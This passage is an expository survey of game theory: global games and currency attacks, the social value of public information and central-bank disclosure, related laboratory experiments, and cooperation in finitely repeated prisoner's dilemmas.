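Investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 0.5, and staying out is risk-dominant when θ is below 0.5. Carlsson and van Damme proved that vanishing noise leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games generally. Random mistakes can also lead to it in evolutionary models whose players don't reason about each other. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2000) proved that vanishing noise still leaves only one outcome in games with more players and more actions, but that outcome may depend on the details of the noise.

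Players can reach this equilibrium without an endless chain of reasoning. As Morris and Shin point out, a player can estimate θ from the signal, treat the other player's two choices as equally likely, and pick the better action. In this game, that rule gives the same choices as the full elimination.

### What the noise costs and what it saves

Whether private noise helps the players depends on which equilibrium they would reach with common knowledge. Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the players always reach the better equilibrium, each earns θ, which averages 0.5. If they always reach the worse one, each earns 0. With very slight private noise, they invest only when θ is above 0.5, and each earns 0.375 on average. This is better than the worse equilibrium, but 0.125 below the better one because the players do not invest when θ is between 0 and 0.5.

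Suppose that players with common knowledge reach the better equilibrium with the same probability for every θ. The noise then makes them better off if that probability is below 75% and worse off if it is above. Equilibrium theory does not determine this probability, so whether the noise helps depends on how people behave.

The players could also tell each other their signals. Morris and Shin report a result by Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris for a version in which each player gets a small extra payoff when the other invests, whether or not they invest themselves. Each then wants the other to invest even when planning to stay out, so players with bad signals would overstate them, and fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the extra payoff is zero or slightly negative, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly and invest whenever that is best for both.

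### When coordination does the harm

The players' failure to coordinate can benefit people outside the group. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, study speculators who can sell a currency whose exchange rate the central bank has promised to hold. If enough of them sell, the bank stops defending the rate, the currency falls and the sellers profit. If too few sell, each seller loses the cost of trading.

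In a simple version of this model, θ is the share of speculators who must attack to break the promise, so a higher θ means a stronger currency. An attack costs 0.25, and each attacker receives 1 if it succeeds. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, all speculators attacking and all refraining are both equilibria.

With slight private noise, a speculator at the cutoff regards every share of attackers from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An attack then succeeds with probability 1 − θ, so attacking is profitable when 1 − θ is above 0.25. The currency falls when θ is below 0.75 and holds when it is above. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, each speculator earns 0.56 on average, compared with 0.75 if they always attacked and 0 if they never did. The currency survives in a quarter of these cases, whereas with common knowledge it could survive in all of them or none.

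The noise also gives the central bank more influence. If attacking cost 0.5 instead of 0.25, the currency would fall only when θ was below 0.5. With common knowledge, the higher cost would leave both equilibria in place for every θ between 0 and 1. If the cost stayed at 0.25 and borrowing extra reserves raised the share of speculators needed from 0.7 to 0.8, nobody would attack, even though an attack by everyone would still succeed. Morris and Shin conclude that when the noise is very small, extra reserves reduce attacks only by changing the speculators' strategies, which they describe as building confidence.

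### Public signals and prices

Private noise leaves a single equilibrium only if players' private information is accurate enough relative to their public information. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, give the exact condition for a currency game like the one above with a public signal added. The standard deviation of the private noise must be at most about 2.5 times the variance of the public noise. If the standard deviation of the public noise is 0.2, the limit for the private noise is about 0.1. Halving the public noise to 0.1 lowers that limit to about 0.025.

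A public signal has this effect because it helps each player predict what the others will do. Morris and Shin suggest that this could explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce something obvious, since each trader learns what the other traders have just heard. Even when there is only one equilibrium, a more precise public signal can change welfare by leading players to rely less on their own information.

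Angeletos and Werning object to the single-equilibrium result mainly because players themselves generate much public information. In their model, speculators trade an asset whose value depends on θ before deciding whether to attack. The asset's price reflects what they know, so it acts as a public signal, and halving the private noise cuts the noise in the price to a quarter. There is one equilibrium when both noises have a standard deviation of 1, but several when the private noise falls to 0.5 and the price noise therefore falls to 0.25. Better private information thus has the opposite effect from the one in Carlsson and van Damme's game. Multiple equilibria also return when the noise is small and players can see roughly how many others are attacking, as depositors can when the news reports a bank run.

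This result depends on how well the price reflects θ. If the asset's value is only loosely related to θ, the price stays noisy however precise the private signals are, and very precise signals again leave one equilibrium. During the Argentine crisis of 2001–2002, people making important economic decisions closely watched the forward price of the peso and the level of bank deposits. Angeletos and Werning's model seems closer to that situation than a model in which traders have only private signals.

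Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, study depositors who decide whether to leave their money in a bank. They show that correlation is the wrong measure of how similar the depositors' private signals are, since more correlated signals can make a large run impossible. The relevant measure is how likely a depositor thinks it is, after seeing their own signal, that another depositor saw the same one. When this probability rises for every signal, the largest possible run gets larger and the smallest gets smaller. A regulator who expects the worst equilibrium should therefore want depositors' information to be less similar, and one who expects the best should want it to be more similar. The same choice arises in the investment game, where common knowledge makes both the best and the worst outcome possible.

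### Laboratory tests

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran a version of the currency game with groups of 15 students. Each student chose between a safe payoff and a risky option that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each student saw a private signal within 10 points of it.

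The students mostly took the risk when Y or their signal was above some cutoff, as the theory predicts. The table shows the cutoffs above which the risky option succeeded. A lower cutoff is better for the group, as long as it is not below the safe payoff.

| Safe payoff | Students needed when Y is 50 | Best cutoff for the group | Predicted with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed when all see Y |
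|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The theory correctly predicted that the cutoff would rise with the safe payoff and with the number of students needed, but it overestimated the cutoffs when the safe payoff was 50. Cutoffs averaged only 2.45 points lower when everyone saw Y, so the risky option succeeded in about 3% more cases. The students earned more with public information. In the currency interpretation, a central bank that publishes what it knows would face slightly more successful attacks.

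Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that public information made outcomes erratic. The range of Y in which the risky option sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed averaged 2.55 points when everyone saw Y and 3.68 points with private signals. When everyone saw Y, the group's cutoff was never close to the worst one possible, which was above 70, so these groups had little need of the protection that private noise can give against the worst equilibrium.

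Other experiments also found little difference between public and private signals, but they differ on which equilibrium players reached. Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter found that players settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium with both kinds of signal. In *When less information is good enough*, Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018) had groups of eight play a stag hunt 100 times, with a safe payoff that changed each time. The risky choice paid 500 if the other player also made it and 100 otherwise. It was therefore risk-dominant when the safe payoff was below 300, and best for both players when the safe payoff was below 500. Play approached the payoff-dominant equilibrium with both kinds of signal. Individual players' cutoffs for the safe payoff ranged from 289 to 511 with private signals and from 344 to 504 with public ones. Van Huyck and colleagues warn that the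 result may be due more to peculiarities of their design than to a general tendency to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the amount of noise in students' signals about a payoff, θ. Pairs of students played 50 rounds in which taking a risk cost 18 and usually paid θ only if both took it. Before seeing a signal, the students knew that θ averaged 50. In theory, students with noisy signals should rely on this high average and take the risk often. Students with precise signals should be more cautious, because a student whose signal is near the cutoff for taking the risk can't tell whether the other student's signal is above or below it. Noise should therefore raise their payoffs.

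| Standard deviation of the noise | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Predicted payoff | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

Instead, the students earned most with the most precise signals. When they saw θ exactly, over 77% of them used the best possible cutoff, 18. Szkup and Trevino then repeated the experiment and asked students what they believed. The students' estimates of θ were mostly accurate, but they overestimated how likely the other student was to take the risk when signals were precise and underestimated it when signals were noisy. Playing with the same partner throughout doesn't seem to explain the efficient play with precise signals, because students also played efficiently when they changed partners every round. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination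 games*, Szkup and Trevino let students choose how precise their signals would be. Those who chose more precise signals set lower cutoffs than the theory predicts, and those who chose less precise ones set higher cutoffs.

Pairs coordinate more easily than large groups. In earlier experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, pairs reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after they had coordinated well in other versions of the game. Heinemann and colleagues' groups of 15 also fell short of the best outcome in the hardest condition for coordination, where the safe payoff was 20 and more students were needed. Their average cutoff was about 40, twice the best possible one, even when everyone saw Y.

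## How precise a public signal should be

Public information mattered in the currency games partly because it could bring back several equilibria. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, avoided that complication by studying a game that always has exactly one equilibrium. They found that everyone can end up worse off when a public signal becomes more precise, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error. This result started a long argument among economists about how much central banks should publish.

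### The beauty-contest model

The model is based on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which entrants win by choosing the faces that most other entrants choose. A very large number of agents each pick a number. An agent loses more the further that number is from an unknown state θ and from the other agents' numbers. The loss depends on squared distances, with weight 1 − r on the distance from θ and weight r on the distances from the other agents' numbers.

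The second part compares an agent's distance from the others with the average agent's distance, so whatever one agent gains by guessing the others well, the rest lose. These gains and losses cancel out across the group, and Morris and Shin measure welfare as minus the average squared distance between the agents' numbers and θ. If everyone knew θ, everyone would choose it, which is also the best outcome for the group.

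Each agent chooses a number, and the best choice is 1 − r times their estimate of θ plus r times their estimate of the average number chosen. Each agent sees a public signal y with precision α and a private signal x with precision β. Suppose r is 3/4, both precisions are 1, y is 100 and one agent's x is 120. That agent's best estimate of θ is 110, halfway between the two signals. The agent also expects the others' private signals to average 110, and so expects their estimates of θ to average 105. By the same reasoning, the agent expects the others' guesses about that average to be 102.5 on average, and each further step halves the remaining distance to the public signal. The agent's best choice is a weighted average of all these estimates, which comes to 104. An agent who cared only about θ would choose 110.

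The general formula takes a few steps. Suppose the other agents put weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on y. Private errors cancel out in a large group, so an agent expects the average number to be k times their own estimate of θ, plus (1 − k)y. The private signal has a weight of β/(α + β) in that estimate, so its weight in the agent's choice is (1 − r + rk) × β/(α + β). In equilibrium this must equal k, and solving gives k = β(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)]. The public signal gets the rest:

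weight on y = α / [α + β(1 − r)]

Accuracy alone would justify a weight of α/(α + β) on the public signal. The factor 1 − r reduces the influence of private information, and the reduction is larger when agents care more about matching each other. Agents are not making a mistake here, because the public signal is the better guide to what other people will do.

### When more precision lowers welfare

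The average squared distance from θ is the sum of two terms, the variance of each signal multiplied by the square of its weight. Expected welfare is therefore

V(α) = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

The table works this out for r = 3/4 and β = 1.

| Public precision α | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight in equilibrium | Welfare with the justified weight | Welfare in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
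| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.89 | −1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.50 | −0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

At α = 1/8 the public signal's error has a variance of 8, and the agents base a third of their choice on it. The group does worse than it would with no public signal, and the signal would have to be four times as precise to match that result.

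An agreement to ignore the signal wouldn't hold. If everyone ignored it, the average number would equal θ, and each agent would gain by giving the signal its justified weight of 0.11. If they all did this, welfare would rise to −0.89. But each agent would then gain by giving the signal more weight, because the others are using it. The best reply to a weight of 0.11 is 0.19, which lowers welfare to −0.94. The best reply to 0.19 is 0.23, which lowers welfare to −1.03, worse than with no signal. The weight keeps rising in this way toward 0.33.

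In this model, more precise private information always raises welfare, and so does more precise public information when agents have no private signals. Public information does harm only when a noisy public signal leads agents to rely less on better private information.

### Svensson's objection and the reply

The press and some economists took the result as a warning against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title, argued that the model supports the opposite conclusion. The slope of V is negative only when α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This requires r to be above 1/2, which means that agents care more about each other than about θ. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) reaches its maximum of 1/8 at r = 3/4, so the variance of the public error must be more than eight times the variance of the private error. At r = 5/8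 or 7/8, it must be more than ten times as large. Svensson found this implausible for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any single trader does, and cited evidence that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones.

A public signal can be precise enough that making it slightly more precise would help, yet still leave the group worse off than having no public signal. Svensson calculates that a public signal is better than none once α exceeds β(2r − 1), which is 1/2 in the example. This threshold is always less than β, so a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is better than none. Comparing a signal with none is also unrealistic, since some public information always exists. If the precision of that information is already 0.05 in the example, welfare starts at −1.25, and any increase that takes precision above 0.25 is an improvement.

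In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both points. They added that when the only choice is whether to publish, the precision required of the public signal can still be high if r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, the public signal has to be at least 90% as precise as the private ones.

Their main response was to drop the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose two agents with r = 1/2 share a mistaken conventional wisdom, which accounts for half of the variance of each private error. The central bank has two equally precise sources, one of which contains the same mistake. The bank's best estimate of θ is the average of the two, and publishing it yields welfare of −0.39. If the bank publishes only the source without the mistake, its announcement is half as precise, but welfare rises to −0.35. The more precise announcement does worse because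 it repeats an error that the agents' private information already contains.

The example supports leaving some data out of an announcement, but not silence, which would give −0.50. The case for leaving data out also depends on how much the conventional wisdom distorts the bank's source. In the calculation above, the shared mistake is twice as large in the bank's source as in the private signals. Svensson considers equal size more sensible, since a bank that simply averaged private opinions would pick up the mistake at the same size. Publishing the best estimate then gives −0.20, well above the −0.35 from publishing the clean source alone. Morris and colleagues also raise a concern outside the formula. Central banks read market prices to learn about the economy, but if a bank has strongly shaped the market's beliefs, those prices may mostly reflect its own opinion.

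### What coordination is worth to the group

Morris and Shin's agents overreact because each of them gains from matching the others, though the group does not. In other settings the group gains too. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) gives a general criterion based on this difference for games with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed signals. The equilibrium degree of coordination, which is r in the beauty contest, is how strongly agents lean towards what they expect others to do. The socially optimal degree, here r*, is how strongly a planner would want them to lean if the planner could choose how agents respond to their signals but couldn't pool the signals.

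The planner would want agents to put a weight of α/[α + β(1 − r*)] on the public signal, which is the equilibrium formula with r* in place of r. Agents therefore overreact to the public signal when r is above r* and underreact when it is below. Bassetto (2024) shows in the lecture slides *More on Social Value of Information* that r* is zero in the beauty contest.

If r equals r*, and agents would also respond correctly to θ if they knew it, more precise public or private information always helps. With r = r* = 3/4 and β = 1, the group's expected payoff rises from −1 with no public signal to −0.67 at α = 1/8, whereas in the beauty contest it fell to −1.33. Repeating Svensson's calculation for any r* shows that, even when r exceeds r*, a more precise public signal can hurt only if r lies more than halfway from r* to 1. When r* = 0, this is his condition that r must exceed 1/2. Ui and Yoshizawa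 (2015) later worked out the value of information for all symmetric games of this kind.

Agents coordinate too little when investment has spillovers. Suppose a firm that invests k earns k × [(1 − r)θ + rK] and pays k²/2, where K is the average investment and r is below 1/2. The equilibrium degree of coordination is r, but the optimal degree is 2r, because each firm ignores how its investment raises other firms' returns. If r is 0.3 and the public and private signals are equally precise, firms give the public signal a weight of 0.59, while the optimal weight is 0.71. In a 2005 version of their paper, *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, Angeletos and Pavan conclude that welfare in such economies always rises when information becomes more accurate or more widely shared.

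Angeletos and Pavan separate accuracy from commonality because changing either signal's precision alters both. Accuracy is how close each agent's forecast is to the truth, and commonality is how far agents share the same forecast error. In one example, competing producers each want to produce less when the others produce more, and the equilibrium is efficient. They benefit from greater accuracy but are hurt by greater commonality, because a shared error leads them all to overproduce at once. Angeletos and Pavan see this as a possible argument for deliberately ambiguous central-bank statements.

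An accurate public signal can do harm if people who knew θ for certain would still respond to it in a way that hurts the group. Suppose each person gains by reacting to θ, but the group would be best off if nobody reacted. A perfectly accurate announcement then produces the largest reaction, and adding noise reduces it.

Bassetto points out that people in two economies with the same r but different values of r* will use their signals in the same way. We therefore can't tell from data on how traders respond to announcements whether the response is excessive. That depends on who gains when traders agree with each other, and economists disagree about this. Hellwig finds that public announcements improve welfare in a monetary economy by reducing price dispersion. Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann think the beauty contest describes financial markets better, because society benefits when prices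 there follow fundamentals instead of opinions about opinions.

### When agents pay for their own information

So far the private signals have been free and fixed. If agents have to buy them, a more precise public signal may lead them to buy less private information. Suppose r is 3/4 and each unit of private precision costs 4, in the same units as V. With no public signal, each agent buys one unit. The average squared distance from θ is then 1 and the cost is 4, so the total payoff is −5. Agents buy this much because three-quarters of the benefit to a buyer comes from beating others in the guessing game, which is worth nothing to the group.

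If we add a public signal with a precision of 1/8, each agent buys half a unit. Their numbers are much further from θ, with an average squared distance of 2.5, but they save 2 in costs and the total improves to −4.5. The agents are better off despite choosing less accurately because the signal cuts their spending on a wasteful contest. A regulator who cares only about accuracy would judge the signal harmful.

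Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, study this crowding out in general and show that agents who use their information efficiently may still acquire the wrong amount of it. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) reports their finding that, in the beauty contest, crowding out can turn the value of public information from negative to positive but never the reverse. Whether public information helps depends on the cost of learning. If every unit of precision costs the same, as in the example, more public information always helps. If extra units quickly become more expensive, agents barely change what they buy, and the range of r in which public information can lower welfare expands towards Morris and Shin's r above 1/2. For a policymaker who doesn't know these costs, the 2022 paper finds that more public information always raises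 worst-case welfare.

*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) studies agents who choose what to learn as well as how much. In this setting, public information can lower welfare even when r is below 1/2. The loss occurs when agents acquire only a little private information.

### Disclosure in a network

In all these models, everyone wants to match the whole population. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2026) instead lets each person want to match particular people, and finds that public disclosure can lower welfare even when welfare includes everyone's full payoff, including the part from matching.

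Bob and Carol work closely together, and each puts a weight of 0.95 on matching the other and 0.05 on matching θ. Ann, who is new to the team, puts 0.2 on matching Bob and 0.8 on matching θ, and neither of the others tries to match her. Private signals have an error variance of 1 and the public signal has an error variance of 19, so someone who cared only about matching θ would give the public signal a weight of 0.05. Bob and Carol each give it 0.51 because each expects the other to use it, while Ann gives it 0.15.

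| | No public signal | Public signal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1.20 | −1.61 | −0.41 |
| Bob | −1.95 | −0.71 | +1.24 |
| Carol | −1.95 | −0.71 | +1.24 |

Ann loses because Bob's choices now vary with the noise in the public signal. She must either follow him away from θ or stay near θ and be further from him. Bob gives the signal this much weight because he and Carol each know what the other has seen. If Carol instead received a separate signal of the same quality, Bob would give the public signal a weight of only 0.05 and Ann's payoff would be −1.12, which is higher than with no public signal.

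The three together still gain 2.06 from the disclosure. A group's total payoff falls only when a small, tightly connected core has many followers. For example, if there were seven people in Ann's position, their combined loss of 2.88 would exceed Bob and Carol's gain of 2.47. In networks where everyone is equally connected, public information always helps, and it helps more when the connections are stronger.

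Ann's position also gives her a reason to hide information. If only Ann had the noisy signal, she would get −1.15 by keeping it to herself and −1.61 by sharing it, even though sharing would benefit the team as a whole.

Murayama suggests that markets have the dangerous shape when a few dealers trade heavily with each other and many smaller firms deal with them. Svensson's objection applies here too, though with less force. In such networks of a core and followers, nobody can lose unless private signals are more than about four times as precise as the public one. This condition is easier to meet than a factor of eight, but still demanding if a central bank provides the public signal.

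### Telling only some people

A central bank can also control how many people hear an announcement. Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, let the bank inform only a share P of the agents in the beauty contest. Informed agents know that some others haven't heard, so they lean on the signal less. The best share is (α + β)/(3rβ), or everyone if this exceeds 1. With r = 3/4 and β = 1, the results are:

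| Public precision α | Welfare if everyone hears | Best share to inform | Welfare at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | −1.33 | 50% | −0.96 |
| 1/2 | −1 | 67% | −0.83 |
| 1 | −0.68 | 89% | −0.67 |
| 1.25 or more | −0.58 or better | 100% | Same |

Cornand and Heinemann conclude that a central bank should always make its announcement as precise as it can and, if the result is still poor, limit how many agents receive it. In their model, limited publicity is never worse than silence. It can help even when the public signal is as precise as the private ones, a case in which extra precision does no harm by Svensson's condition. The gains are modest, though. At α = 1/8, informing half the agents improves on silence by only 0.04.

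Cornand and Heinemann suggest limiting the audience through speeches, interviews with a few journalists, or releases at irregular times. But news leaks out, and a public institution that tells only some traders invites complaints of unfairness. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2011), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, show that blurring the message works as well in theory as limiting the audience. Everyone receives the announcement with a little noise of their own, as if each listener had interpreted a vague speech differently. Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer this method because it treats everyone alike.

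They tested both methods on 126 participants, mostly students, in groups of seven. Each participant chose a number between their private and public signals, with r = 0.85. The public signal was as accurate as the private one in some groups and less accurate in others. The table gives the average weight participants put on the public signal, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets.

| | Weight justified by accuracy | Everyone sees the signal | Five of seven see it | Everyone sees a blurred version |
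|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate signals | 0.50 | 0.68 (0.87) | 0.48 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Less accurate public signal | 0.40 | 0.74 (0.82) | 0.50 (0.43) | 0.47 (0.43) |

Participants overreacted to a fully public signal, but by less than the theory predicts, and both methods reduced the overreaction. Every group played the fully public version first, so experience might explain part of the reduction, although the weights didn't change noticeably between the first and second halves of each stage. Contrary to the theory, participants put more weight on the fully public signal in the groups where it was less accurate.

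Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, found the same partial overreaction in another experiment, and it grew as matching the others became more important. They infer that people underestimate how much a public signal reveals about what others believe. In Baeriswyl and Cornand's game with equally accurate signals, someone who expected the others to weight their signals by accuracy, and chose the best reply, would put a weight of 0.71 on the public signal, close to the 0.68 observed. In the beauty contest with α = 1/8, agents who stopped reasoning at the same step would get −0.94, which is better than the −1 they would get with no public signal or the −1.33 they would get by reasoning all the way.

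Baeriswyl and Cornand's experiment measures how strongly people react to a public signal, but it can't show that weakening those reactions makes a group better off. Participants earned money for making choices close to one another's, and these earnings didn't cancel out across the group. In a large group with these payoffs, the optimal degree of coordination is 0.85, the same as the equilibrium degree, so a strong response to a public signal is efficient. With equally accurate signals, rational players would expect 357 points a round when all seven see the signal clearly, 244 when all seven see a blurred version and 227 when only five see it clearly.

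## Repeated games: unknown types, unknown endings, limited memory and imperfect monitoring

When the same two players meet many times, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. This can be enough to support cooperation if there is always a good chance of another round, but not if both players know which round is the last and both reason perfectly. In the game used earlier, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and the other earns 0. Two perfect reasoners who know that they will play this game 100 times defect every time. They earn 100 points each, when they could have earned 300 each by cooperating.

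They get there by backward induction, reasoning from the last round back to the first, which Flood and Dresher's two players did not do. A mediator who gives each player private advice can't help either, as Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. The players don't need to know the exact length. If they know that there will be at most 17 rounds, both will defect in round 17 if they reach it, and the argument starts from there. The argument does need a game with only one equilibrium. In a repeated stag hunt, hunters can credibly threaten to hunt hare in the last round, so earlier behaviour can still be punished.

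The argument also requires players to know more the longer the game is, as Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) show in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*. In the last round, it is enough that each player cares only about their own payoff. In the round before, each must also know this about the other. One round earlier, each must know that the other knows it, and so on. In a 100-round game, the first round requires 99 such layers of knowledge, and cooperation can arise if any layer is missing or a player can't follow the chain.

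### A small doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, remove one layer by giving one player, Column, a small doubt about the other, Row. Column thinks that Row is probably rational, but that there is a 10% chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. With the payoffs above, their proof runs as follows:

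1. If Row ever does something that tit-for-tat would not do, it becomes common knowledge that Row is rational. Backward induction then applies, and both players earn 1 in every remaining round.
2. Suppose that n rounds remain and Column has just cooperated. Column can go on cooperating until Row defects, and defect from then on. This earns 3n against a tit-for-tat player. Against a rational Row, the worst case is 0 once and 1 in each later round. The average is at least 1.2n − 0.9, and Column's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well.
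3. A rational Row can share in this by imitating tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player never ends up more than 5 points behind the opponent, because the opponent can exploit it at most once more than it exploits the opponent. Allowing for the case in which Column has just defected, Row can count on at least 1.2n − 7.2.
4. If Row defects first, Row gets at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in all. If Row imitates tit-for-tat, the worst case is 0 now and 1.2(n − 1) − 7.2 afterwards. Imitation is better whenever more than 62 rounds remain.
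5. Until then, Column faces an opponent who behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns Column 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3. Every defection costs something, so Column can afford only a limited number of them.

Together, these limits mean that one player or the other defects in no more than about 330 rounds, whether the game has a thousand rounds or a million. Unless another equilibrium is better for both players, they cooperate in every round until 63 remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, each then earns at least 2,811 points, compared with 1,000 if Row's rationality were common knowledge. If the chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player is 1% instead of 10%, Row is sure to imitate one only while more than 602 rounds remain.

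These bounds are loose. Kreps and colleagues work out a case in which Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat. Their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, though Column should defect only in the last one.

Cooperation can last even when Column knows that Row is rational, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because both gain from it. Kreps and colleagues add further layers of doubt about what each player knows, and find that cooperation lasts until near the end as long as Row's rationality isn't common knowledge. If someone then publicly announced that Row is rational, neither player would learn anything new about Row, but both would lose most of their earnings.

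The kind of doubt matters, however. If Column thought that Row might be someone who always cooperates, Column would defect against that person too, so Row would gain nothing by imitating them. Doubts about payoffs also give a weaker result. Suppose each player thinks that the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. One equilibrium then has cooperation until the last few rounds, but others do not. Cooperation requires both players to have this doubt. If only Column's payoffs are in doubt, everyone knows that Row will defect in the last round. Even a Column who likes mutual cooperation will then defect in that round, and the backward argument applies again.

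A player could plausibly suspect an opponent of playing tit-for-tat, since many people return like for like. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it predicted behaviour well.

### An ending that is not common knowledge

Even slight doubt about the length of a game can sustain cooperation, as doubt about the other player can. Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that cooperation is possible even if the players always know the number of rounds, T, to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε, they both know T exactly, both know that they both know it, and so on for εT layers. If T were 10,000 and ε were 0.01, there would be 100 such layers 99% of the time, while backward induction would need 9,999. With this small departure from common knowledge of T, an equilibrium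 can come close to any average outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. In Neyman's earlier discussion paper, the margin is a single round.

The email game seemed to show the opposite, because the missing upper layers of knowledge stopped the hunters from cooperating. In both games, the reasoning starts from a case in which cooperation is certain to be a mistake. In the email game, this is the day without a stag, and doubt leads the hunters not to cooperate even on days when there is one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is the last round, and the players' certainty leads them to defect in earlier rounds too, unless doubt interrupts this reasoning.

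*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) gives a simple example of this. Two business partners each choose every day whether to work or shirk. Working lowers the worker's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so each gets 1 if both work and 0 if both shirk. Each day has a 10% chance of being a given partner's last, and the partnership ends when either leaves. Each partner knows their own leaving date from the start but not the other's.

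Suppose that both partners plan to work until the other shirks or their own last day arrives. Ann, who leaves tomorrow, would save 1 by shirking today. If she works today, her partner will work tomorrow too, unless the partner leaves today or tomorrow. The partner stays through both days with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the partner's work is worth 2 to Ann, so working today brings her an expected 1.62. She therefore works today and shirks only on her last day. In general, this plan is an equilibrium if the chance that a partner stays through two days is at least the cost of working divided by its benefit to the other, here 1/2. The same condition applies when the partners know neither date. If they announced their dates to each other, the earlier one would be common knowledge and neither would ever work.

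The plan fails if the partners are likely to have the same date, perhaps because both depend on one big client. Ann would then suspect that her partner was also about to leave and would shirk tomorrow whatever she did today. With these payoffs, the plan fails whenever the chance of identical dates is 1/3 or more. Salmi shows that cooperation can survive even then, as long as the chance is below 100%, if the partners work for a long time and then start to shirk at random as their own dates approach. If one partner keeps working through this phase, the other has reason to think that partner's date is further off. The average payoff approaches that of full cooperation as the expected length of the partnership grows.

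Salmi suggests that organisations facing big changes may want to tell employees privately instead of publicly. In the model, employees also gain from this because they keep helping each other. But the model leaves out other uses of early notice, such as looking for another job, which would matter more to many people. It is also unclear how readily people use ignorance to sustain cooperation. When Bruttel and colleagues let pairs choose not to know the length of a game, the pairs who didn't know avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end but cooperated less in the middle.

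Cooperation can survive even a commonly known ending if the players ignore small gains. In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to an opponent who cooperates until someone defects is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. This earns 302 points (99 × 3 + 5), less than 1% more than the 300 from cooperating throughout. A player content to be within 1% of the best possible total would therefore have no reason to defect.

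In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. Roy Radner applied the idea to firms in 1980, in a paper republished as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009). A cartel of any given duration is possible if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, but if there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every such equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. The weak point is that the result depends on when a player judges the gain. Gaining two points by defecting in round 100 is trivial next to a total of 300, but in that round it is the difference between 5 and 3, so a player who reconsiders at the end will defect. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, offer a reason why players might not reconsider. If one strategy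 is available without effort and working out another takes effort, the effort can outweigh the gain.

### Too little memory to count the rounds

A player who wants to defect only in the last round has to know when that round comes. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that limited memory can therefore make cooperation possible, even when both players know all the facts and want only to maximise their payoffs.

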